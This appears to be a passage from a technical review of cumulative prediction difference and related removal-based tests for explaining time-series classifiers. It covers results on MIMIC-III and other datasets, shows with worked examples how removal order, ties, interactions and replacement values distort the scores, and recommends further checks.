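Jang and colleagues computed CPD on five more real datasets with a 10% budget. Zheng and colleagues also used two of these, PAM and Epilepsy. Boiler contains simulated sensor data from hot water boilers, some with a faulty valve. Wafer contains measurements from semiconductor manufacturing. In Freezer, the network has to tell which of two household freezers produced a record of power use. The table is based on the assumption that the 10% is a percentage of all cells.

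| Dataset | Cells removed | TIMING | Integrated gradients | Extrmask | ContraLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 154 | 0.597 | 0.549 | 0.305 | 0.051 |
| PAM | 1,020 | 0.602 | 0.573 | 0.380 | 0.059 |
| Boiler | 72 | 1.578 | 0.752 | 0.400 | 0.496 |
| Epilepsy | 18 | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| Wafer | 15 | 0.674 | 0.500 | 0.202 | 0.121 |
| Freezer | 30 | 0.409 | 0.405 | 0.176 | 0.176 |

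The paper's most consistent finding is that integrated gradients beats both mask-learning methods on all six datasets. The result also holds when removed features are replaced with averages instead of zeros. Wafer and Freezer add little to this second check, since their results are identical under both replacements, probably because their series are already centred on zero.

TIMING's lead over integrated gradients varies widely. TIMING more than doubles the CPD of integrated gradients on Boiler and is clearly ahead on Wafer. On Freezer the difference is 0.004 with standard errors of about 0.11, so the two are level. On MIMIC-III, when removed values are replaced with averages, TIMING ties with GradSHAP at 0.250, and integrated gradients is just behind at 0.243.

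The TimeX++ result on Wafer looks like a fault. Its CPD is 0.000 with a standard error of 0.000, so removing the method's highest-ranked points had almost no effect in any repetition. Even a poor ranking would usually include a few points that matter. The method may have given nearly every point the same score, or selected points that were already close to zero.

On MIMIC-III, Jang and colleagues repeated the test with a Transformer and a convolutional network. These are the results at $K = 50$, with retained accuracy again measured after removing 20% at once:

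| Method | Transformer, CPD | Transformer, retained accuracy | Convolutional, CPD | Convolutional, retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.109 | 0.974 | 1.173 | 0.874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.103 | 0.974 | 0.925 | 0.905 |
| Extrmask | 0.052 | 0.973 | 0.480 | 0.896 |
| ContraLSP | 0.011 | 0.955 | 0.132 | 0.583 |

The methods rank in the same order on CPD as with the recurrent network, but the scale of the scores differs. Integrated gradients scores nine times higher on the convolutional network than on the Transformer, because the convolutional network's predictions change much more when readings are removed. CPD can be used to compare attributions for the same network, but a higher value on another network doesn't mean the attribution is better.

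ContraLSP's result on the convolutional network is the most extreme reversal in the paper. Removing 20% of the record changed the predicted class for 42% of patients with ContraLSP and 9.5% with integrated gradients, yet ContraLSP had the lowest CPD of the eight methods tested. When the budget doubled from 50 to 100 cells, ContraLSP's CPD rose from 0.132 to 0.313, while integrated gradients' CPD rose by less than half. A test that stops at 50 or 100 cells seems to miss most of what ContraLSP selects.

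### Synthetic data

In the Switch-Feature data, one of three features is the correct answer at each of 100 time steps, so 100 of the 300 cells are correct. Jang and colleagues used precision and recall to measure how well each method recovers these cells, averaging both over different thresholds for counting a cell as selected.

| Method | CPD, 10% removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
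| TIMING | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.434 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.196 | 0.918 | 0.433 |
| LIME | 0.195 | 0.949 | 0.391 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.191 | 0.902 | 0.374 |
| Extrmask | 0.174 | 0.978 | 0.745 |
| ContraLSP | 0.158 | 0.970 | 0.851 |

Extrmask and ContraLSP recover the correct cells best but have lower CPD than the other four methods. Jang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the two methods describe the data well but the model less well. This is plausible, because the network may have learned a different rule from the one that generated the labels.

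The measures could also disagree when the network has learned the right rule. CPD removes only 30 cells, and the list of 100 correct cells doesn't rank them by influence. A method could select all 100 and still put weak ones first. Another could find the 30 strongest and miss the rest, which would give it a high CPD and low recall.

Masks also have an advantage in recall that is unrelated to how they rank cells. A mask with values near 0 or 1 selects the same cells at almost any threshold. Integrated gradients spreads its scores out, so few cells pass a high threshold even if it ranks every cell correctly. CPD uses only the order of the scores. Precision is above 0.9 for every method in the table, so the differences in CPD between methods probably come mostly from which correct cells each method ranks first.

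The second synthetic dataset, State, doesn't show the same disagreement. No method had a higher CPD than LIME's 0.163, and LIME's precision was also high, at 0.944. Extrmask did badly on every measure, with a CPD of 0.055, precision of 0.557 and recall of 0.012. Enguehard reported a recall of 0.781 for Extrmask on synthetic data, in a paper that Jang and colleagues cite as having used State. A gap that large suggests that the settings or the network differed, so Extrmask's low CPD on State may not be typical of the method.

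### Independent checks

Jang and colleagues proposed both the scores and TIMING, the method that does best on them. This is more of a concern for TIMING's lead over integrated gradients, which is often small and depends on settings they chose, than for the lead of integrated gradients over the masks. That lead is large on most datasets, and other researchers invented integrated gradients and GradSHAP years earlier. But the same team wrote the test and ran every method, so a mistake in the test or in how they ran the methods could affect all the comparisons.

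The closest thing to a replication comes from *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do machine learning research. The researchers took the code of five published papers, including *TIMING*, deleted the proposed method from each and asked agents to invent a better one. To check their setup, they put the deleted methods back and found that the published scores "could be reproduced with small deviations". They report this about their tasks in general.

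Garikaparthi and colleagues kept the original evaluation scripts and the original versions of the competing methods, so their check supports the claim that the code produces roughly the published numbers. It can't reveal whether the code computes CPD correctly or whether feature occlusion used the wrong replacement, because any such error would be in both sets of results. To find such an error, someone would have to rewrite the test from the definitions.

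An agent running on GPT-5 also beat the published solution to the task taken from *TIMING*, the only ICML spotlight paper among the sources of the five tasks. This was the only one of the agent's 15 runs across those tasks that improved on existing methods. But a general-purpose agent with at most a day to work still found a method that scored higher, so TIMING is not close to the best achievable score on these measures.

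Kim and colleagues also use CPD in *Delta-XAI*, but all three researchers who wrote *TIMING* worked on that paper, so it is not an independent check. Other groups have tested integrated gradients on hospital records without using CPD to measure faithfulness. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with Dynamask, FIT, WinIT and other methods on MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV, using five network configurations and a random baseline. They removed the highest-ranked events together, so their comparison can't confirm or contradict the order that CPD gives.

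Yeo and colleagues' setup would suit a replication well because several of their networks read a patient's record as a list of events instead of a full grid. An evaluator can therefore delete a measurement outright, which is one of the three ways they remove events. Running CPD on those networks would show whether integrated gradients keeps its lead when there are no zeros to fill in and no missing cells to rank.

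## Where the step-by-step scores can mislead

CPD and CPP avoid cancellation by adding up the sizes of successive changes in the prediction. But each change depends on which features the evaluator has already removed and what values replaced them. So a poor attribution can still beat a better one, and the same attribution can get very different scores.

### The order of removal

If a model's output is a plain sum of contributions, CPD does not depend on the order in which the evaluator removes a given set of features. This no longer holds when the model converts the sum into a probability. Suppose a model adds a constant of 1 to four contributions, +3, +3, −3 and −3, and converts the total $s$ with the formula $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The total, or logit, is 1, which gives a probability of 0.731. All four features are equally strong, so every order is a correct ranking by strength.

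| Signs in order of removal | Logit after each step | Changes in probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, −, +, − | −2, 1, −2, 1 | 0.612, 0.612, 0.612, 0.612 | 2.45 |
| +, +, −, − | −2, −5, −2, 1 | 0.612, 0.113, 0.113, 0.612 | 1.45 |
| −, +, −, + | 4, 1, 4, 1 | 0.251, 0.251, 0.251, 0.251 | 1.00 |
| −, −, +, + | 4, 7, 4, 1 | 0.251, 0.017, 0.017, 0.251 | 0.54 |

These totals are for one class, so CPD with both classes counted is twice as large. The highest total is more than four times the lowest, although the evaluator removes the same four features each time and the net change is always zero. A change in the logit moves the probability a lot when the probability is near 0.5 and hardly at all when it is near 0 or 1. Alternating between positive and negative features, starting with a positive one, keeps moving the prediction across the range around 0.5. Removing both negative features first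 pushes the probability to 0.999, where it can hardly rise further.

Because of this, a wrong ranking can score higher than the correct one. If the two negative contributions are slightly stronger, at −3.1 each, and the constant is raised to 1.2, the logit is still 1. The correct ranking now puts the negative features first and has a total of 0.50. A ranking that wrongly starts with a +3 feature and then alternates between negative and positive features has a total of 2.50.

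Jang and colleagues say not to order points by the signs of their attributions. This prevents deliberate alternation between positive and negative points, but a ranking by absolute value can still alternate by chance. A method could even be tuned to produce such a ranking without breaking the rule. In the table, alternating from a negative feature scores lower than removing both positive features first, so alternation does not always help.

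The same curve makes CPD less sensitive to opposing features when the model is confident, even though CPD is meant to give equal credit to supporting and opposing features of the same size. At a logit of 4, the probability is 0.982. Removing a −3 feature raises it by 0.017, while removing a +3 feature lowers it by 0.251, about 15 times as much.

An evaluator can avoid both problems in this model by adding up changes in the logit, which Li and Padman used to measure the effect of masking. Each removal then counts as 3 or 3.1, and the correct ranking scores higher after two removals and the same after four. But the logit has no upper limit, so a rise in probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 counts as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91, although few users would care about the first. In a neural network, the order of removal can still matter on the logit scale because features interact.

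#### Ties

When features have equal scores, the attribution doesn't determine the order in which the test removes them. Many sorting routines leave tied items in the order in which they were stored. Suppose a mask gives 300 cells of a hospital record a value of 1, and the software stores the record hour by hour. The first 50 cells removed then come from the earliest hours, so CPD at $K = 50$ partly measures how much the network relies on early readings.

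When a mask's values are close to 0 or 1, as ContraLSP's are, the order of its top cells is likely to be arbitrary. Exact ties may be rare, but a difference between 0.9991 and 0.9987 could easily come from chance in training. An evaluator could check by retraining the mask from a different random start and seeing whether the top cells stay in the same order.

To handle ties, the evaluator can break them at random several times and average the results. In the first example, the two orders missing from the table each give 1.73, and the average over all six orders of signs is 1.48. With 20 random tie-breaks and $K = 50$, the evaluator needs 1,001 model runs per patient, or about a million for a sample of 1,000 patients. The spread across tie-breaks is also worth reporting, because the test hasn't separated two methods if the spread is wider than the gap between their scores.

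An evaluator could also shuffle the whole top $K$, not just tied features. The correct and the alternating rankings in the second example would then get the same score, because they contain the same features. But CPD would still depend on the features' signs. Starting from a logit of 1, removing two +3 features gives a total of 0.72, removing two −3 features gives 0.27, and removing one of each gives an average of 0.86 over the two orders.

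### Features that interact

Each step of CPD measures a feature's effect after the features ranked above it have been removed. If features interact, that effect can be quite different from the effect of removing the feature from the full input. Three models, each with two features and an output of 0 or 1, show how. Both features are present at the start, and a positive effect means removing the feature lowers the output.

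| The output is 1 when | Output at the start and after each removal | Sum of changes | Net change | Effect of removing one feature alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is present (OR) | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both are present (AND) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exactly one is present (XOR) | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

For $n$ features and an output $f$, the Shapley value in the last column is the average effect over every order of removal:

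$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[f\big(x_{\setminus B_\pi(i)}\big) - f\big(x_{\setminus (B_\pi(i)\,\cup\,\{i\})}\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders and $B_\pi(i)$ is the set of features removed before feature $i$ in that order. CPD uses a single order, the one in the ranking, and takes absolute values before adding.

In the OR model, removing the first feature has no effect because the other is enough on its own. Removing the second changes the output by 1. If lactate at hour 10 and lactate at hour 11 are redundant in this way, CPD depends on whether both are among the $K$ features removed. Suppose the output is 0.9 if at least one of them is present, plus 0.1 if an unrelated heart rate reading is present. At $K = 1$, a ranking that starts with lactate scores 0 and one that starts with heart rate scores 0.1. At $K = 2$, a ranking that puts both lactate readings first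 scores 0.9.

Redundancy can distort CPP more. Suppose any one of a patient's 48 lactate values is enough to sustain the prediction, and an attribution ranks all 48 lowest. Removing the lowest 47 would not change the prediction, so the attribution would get a perfect CPP of zero even though it ranks the variable the prediction depends on as least important. Removing all 48 values at once would reveal the mistake, but effects within the group could cancel out.

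XOR causes a different error. CPD is 2 and the net change is 0, the same as for two features with strong opposing effects. But each XOR feature raises the output when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by removing each feature alone from the full input. Removing either XOR feature raises the output, whereas removing one opposing feature raises it and removing the other lowers it.

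The Shapley value of each XOR feature is zero, because its two effects cancel in the average. Integrated gradients also gives both features zero if the model computes XOR as $a + b - 2ab$, because the gradients along the line from zeros to the input average to zero. A ranking based on either method would put the pair last, and CPP would correctly penalise it. Leave-one-out scores are nonzero for both features in the XOR model but zero for both in the OR model.

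The evaluator can include a second context by also running the test in reverse, starting from a record with every feature overwritten and restoring the features in rank order. In the OR model, the first feature restored changes the output by 1, although removing it first had no effect. For two features, averaging a feature's signed effects when removed first and when restored first gives its Shapley value. With more features, the two runs cover only two of many contexts, and the nearly empty records in the second run are unlikely to resemble real patients.

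#### Labelling how a feature acts

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) proposes a more direct check for models that use tabular data. It compares a feature's effect in the full input with its effect when every other feature comes from a different record. If the two effects agree, the feature acts on its own. If they have opposite signs, the context reverses its effect, as in XOR. If the effect is weaker in the full input, the feature may be redundant, meaning the others supply the same information, or gated, meaning another feature has switched it off.

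A standard measure of interaction gives the same value in the last two cases. For two features, it is the output with both, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. In the OR model, where the first feature is redundant, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Now suppose an AND model has an input with only the first feature on and a reference with only the second on. The output is on only when the first feature comes from the input and the second from the reference, so the measure is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1 again. Here the first feature affects the output only if the second is on, and in the input the second is off.

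In tests on functions with known logic, Oh found that interaction values alone never distinguished redundancy from gating, while the labels identified them with an accuracy of 0.74 to 0.76. On eight real datasets, 45% to 57% of feature pairs with nearly equal Shapley-based scores had different labels. Positive and negative values of the interaction measure can cancel too, because its sign can vary with the record used for comparison, so Oh also reports its average absolute value.

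With a single set of replacement values, an evaluator could label the top 50 features of a hospital record in 102 model runs, about twice as many as for CPD. If the CPD at $K = 50$ comes mostly from redundant features, it would probably change sharply with $K$, so it would help to check for this before comparing methods at a single value of $K$.

### Small changes that add up

A hundred changes of 0.002 add up to 0.2 if their direction is ignored. When half raise the prediction and half lower it, the prediction ends where it began, but the step-by-step score is the same as if one feature had moved it by 0.2.

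This matters most for CPP, which is supposed to show that the lowest-ranked features are unimportant. Suppose each of the bottom 100 features in one attribution changes the probability by 0.002, while the bottom 100 in another include 99 with no effect and one that changes the probability by 0.15. CPP is 0.20 for the first and 0.15 for the second, so the second scores better even though it ranks an important feature near the bottom.

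Long inputs make the problem worse. If each change has size $c$ and a random direction, the sum of the absolute changes after $n$ steps is $nc$, while the net change is typically about $c\sqrt{n}$. A 10% budget covers 15 cells in Wafer and 1,020 in PAM. With a change of 0.002 per cell, CPP would be 0.03 on Wafer and 2.04 on PAM, although the typical net change on PAM would be only about 0.06. A lower CPP on a shorter input therefore doesn't mean that the attribution is better.

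On MIMIC-III, ContraLSP's top 50 cells had a CPD of 0.013, or 0.00026 per step, which gives a rough idea of how large these small changes are. Integrated gradients scored 0.342, or 0.0068 per step. If weak cells typically add as little as ContraLSP's did, accumulation can't account for much of that score. The per-step estimate would be too low if many of ContraLSP's cells were missing values that the test couldn't change. Steps of this size would matter more for CPP, because over 614 cells, or 40% of a record, they would add up to 0.16.

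An evaluator can report the largest single change next to CPP, which would be 0.002 for the first attribution above and 0.15 for the second. Summing the squared changes gives 0.0004 and 0.0225, which also puts the two attributions in the opposite order from CPP. The evaluator can also ignore changes below a threshold, such as the one Oh uses for the smallest relevant effect, a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output. But a threshold would also discard a hundred changes of 0.002 in the same direction, which together would move the prediction by 0.2 and would be visible in the net change.

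### Inputs unlike the training data

Overwriting a reading can produce a record unlike any in the network's training data. A lactate series of 2.1, 2.3, 0 and 2.4 describes no real patient, and the network's response to it may be weak evidence of how it uses lactate. Removing features one at a time doesn't prevent this. After 50 removals, the record is the same as if the evaluator had overwritten all 50 cells together, and the evaluator has also measured the network's response to 49 other partly erased records.

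Sequential removal can magnify the problem because, if the network's predictions swing back and forth on strange records, CPD includes every swing. With two classes, each step can add as much as 2, so CPD at $K = 50$ could in principle reach 100, while the net change in a probability cannot exceed 1. Early steps are safer than later ones because they leave more of the record intact.

#### Retraining and imputation

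Researchers working on images proposed two well-known remedies. One is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), from 2019. The evaluator overwrites the top-ranked features throughout the training and test data, trains a new network on the altered data and measures how far its accuracy falls. The altered test inputs now resemble the data the network was trained on, but the attribution was meant to explain the original network.

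ROAR would work poorly with CPD because the evaluator would have to train a new network for each of the 50 steps, and the difference between two successive networks would include chance variation from training as well as the effect of the removed feature.

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", followed in 2022. It keeps the original network and uses noisy linear imputation, which fills in each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise. Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) use ROAD in *Smaller is Better* to test explanations of traffic sign classifiers. They prefer it to ROAR because it needs no retraining, and to simple deletion because the altered images stay closer to the training data.

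An evaluator could use this kind of imputation at every step of CPD. In hospital data, though, the neighbouring values would often come from the hours just before and after, so imputation would hardly change a steady reading. Kim and colleagues' forward-filling has the same limitation.

Recent studies handle removed features in different ways. Pandey and colleagues retrain in one of their tests and set points to zero in the other. Oh fills in values from other records, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the one being explained. Random records can create unrealistic combinations, such as a very high systolic blood pressure with a very low diastolic one. Similar records avoid most of these, but they change what the test measures. If the rest of the record predicts a reading well, the replacement will be close to the original, and a reading that the model uses heavily will look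 unimportant. Sarpong and Commey note that random and similar replacements agree only when the features are independent.

### Replacement values that resemble a class

A replacement value can also look like evidence for one of the classes. Suppose a network treats a record full of zeros as typical of a survivor. If the network predicts that a patient will survive, replacing the patient's most important readings with zeros may strengthen that prediction, even if the attribution is right.

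In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested how often removal tests behave differently across classes. They trained ResNet and InceptionTime networks on four datasets: FordA and FordB (engine recordings), Wafer (the semiconductor dataset that Jang and colleagues also used) and ElectricDevices (seven classes of household appliance). For 300 test inputs per class, they computed attributions with five methods, including integrated gradients and feature occlusion. They then overwrote each series 2% at a time, up to 50%, with six types of replacement and a range of constants from −2 to 2.

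Their measure is the degradation score from *Restricting the Flow*:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p^{\downarrow}_i - p^{\uparrow}_i\big)$$

Here $p^{\uparrow}_i$ is the class probability after $i$ removal steps from the top of the ranking, and $p^{\downarrow}_i$ is the class probability after $i$ steps from the bottom. A good attribution has a positive score because removing its top features lowers the probability more than removing its bottom features. A score near zero means the ranking made no difference.

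To take account of the classes, they subtract a penalty. With two classes, the penalty is half the absolute difference between the average scores of the classes. If both classes have the same number of inputs, the adjusted score is simply the lower of the two class averages. For ElectricDevices, the penalty is half the average difference between pairs of classes. These are the results for InceptionTime with zeros as replacements:

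| Dataset | Integrated gradients | After adjustment | Feature occlusion | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 0.091 | 0.013 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.187 | 0.118 | 0.269 | 0.162 |

On FordA, the average score of 0.205 for feature occlusion combines a score of about 0.41 for one class with zero for the other. The replacements with the best averages often had the largest differences between classes. Scores fell less on ElectricDevices, but averaging over pairs of its seven classes may hide some of the differences.

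The choice of replacement could also reverse a result. On Wafer with InceptionTime, feature occlusion scored 0.278 when the replacement was zeros, which suggests a good ranking, and −0.204 when it was random noise, which suggests a ranking that is worse than useless. On ElectricDevices with ResNet, its adjusted score was 0.269 when the replacement was 0.5 and −0.005 when it was −1.

Baer and colleagues did not compute CPD, but the mechanism doesn't depend on how the changes are added up. If zeros push the prediction towards survival, removing readings from a patient with a predicted survival probability of 0.95 may only move that probability slightly closer to 1, whichever readings are removed first. Most patients in intensive care survive, so the average CPD on MIMIC-III could include many patients for whom the test is insensitive. All the methods are tested on the same patients, so this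 doesn't automatically favour one of them, but the comparison might then depend mostly on how each method does on predicted deaths. Reporting CPD separately for each predicted class would show whether it does, and wouldn't need any extra model runs.

Differences in degradation scores between classes can have causes other than the replacement. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, followed up with eight synthetic datasets in which they knew where the informative pattern was. The classes differed in the pattern's height or length. In seven of the eight datasets, the attributions located the pattern better for the class where it was higher or longer, so their quality seemed to vary between classes. But the degradation score favoured the other class in six of the eight. Across datasets and classes, the rank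 correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291.

The known locations aren't a perfect standard either. A network might recognise a long pattern from its edges, and an attribution that highlighted only the edges would be faithful but score badly on location. The researchers also removed as many points as the pattern contained, so in the datasets that varied its length, they removed 30 points for one class and 60 for the other. Still, such weak correlations mean that success on a removal test is poor evidence that an attribution has found the informative part of the input.

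*xaitimesynth* (2026) describes a Python package for running location tests of this kind. Its measures include the share of total attribution that falls inside the known region and whether the highest-scoring points lie there. These tests need no replacement values, so an evaluator can use them to check whether a suspicious result comes from the replacement, provided there is reason to think the network learned the intended pattern.

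### Baselines that match the test

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros measures each reading against zero. A removal test that replaces readings with zeros makes the same comparison. A method with another baseline may score worse on this test even if it is just as faithful to the network.

Suppose a model's risk score is 0.01 times heart rate plus 0.2 times lactate. A patient has a heart rate of 90 and a lactate of 4, and the averages are 85 and 2. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes 0.90 to heart rate and 0.80 to lactate. With a baseline of the averages, it attributes 0.05 to heart rate and 0.40 to lactate. The table shows the result of removing only the top-ranked reading.

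| Baseline of the attribution | Top reading | Change when replaced by zero | Change when replaced by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Heart rate | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Averages | Lactate | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Each attribution scores better than the other on the test that uses its own baseline, and neither is wrong about the model. A clinician would probably find it more useful to compare a patient with an average patient than with one whose heart has stopped.

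Having a baseline that matched the replacement value could have helped integrated gradients in Jang and colleagues' tests with zeros. But matching can't explain its whole lead over Extrmask on MIMIC-III, since it also led when the replacements were averages. A comparison with GradSHAP, which averages over randomly drawn baselines, gives weak evidence that matching helped. With 10% of the record removed, integrated gradients was ahead of GradSHAP by 0.027 with zeros and behind by 0.007 with averages, but both gaps are within the standard errors. On PAM, integrated gradients was ahead with both replacements.

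A better check would compute integrated gradients from both baselines and test each version with both replacements. If the version with a zero baseline also led when the evaluator replaced readings with averages, the match between baseline and replacement wouldn't explain its lead. Feature occlusion needs the same check, because its scores depend directly on the value it substitutes for each reading.

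### Checks that expose these problems

Random rankings give the score to expect from an attribution with no information. Their CPP also includes the small changes that removing any set of features would produce, so if a method's CPP is no lower, there is no evidence that the method can identify unimportant features. On MIMIC-III, it would help to randomly rank all cells and, separately, only the measured ones, because removing a missing cell may have no effect. Comparison with random rankings can be revealing even for an established method, as it was for integrated gradients on Pandey and colleagues' animal sounds.

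An evaluator could also try to maximise CPD by removing, at each step, the feature that changes the prediction most. In the logistic example with four equal strengths, this procedure starts with a positive feature, then alternates signs, and reaches the maximum CPD of 2.45. If an attribution method scores close to a ranking built this way on real data, the evaluator should check whether shuffling the method's top features lowers its score. Building the ranking takes about 75,600 model runs for 50 steps on one hospital record, so it is practical only for a small sample of patients.

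The most informative budget to add is $K = 1$. The test then removes only one feature, so the result can't depend on the order of earlier removals or on small changes adding up. This test can still miss redundant features, which show up at larger budgets, so the whole curve is worth reporting.

Evaluators should report results for different replacements separately. On Wafer, feature occlusion's two scores were 0.278 and −0.204. Averaging them would give 0.037, which looks like a weak attribution and hides the disagreement between the tests. At least one replacement should differ from the baselines of all the methods under test. Baer and colleagues also recommend using replacements that push predictions towards different classes.

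Reports of CPD should include the net change. If CPD is high but the net change is low, the individual steps can help explain the gap. Many tiny steps suggest that small changes have added up. If there are a few large steps, removing each feature responsible on its own from the full record helps distinguish opposing evidence from an interaction like XOR.

Readers also need to know how the evaluator broke ties, how many features were removed at each step, and whether CPD covers one class or all of them. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, such as its baseline. If a paper reports the baseline but not the replacement value, readers can't tell whether the two match.
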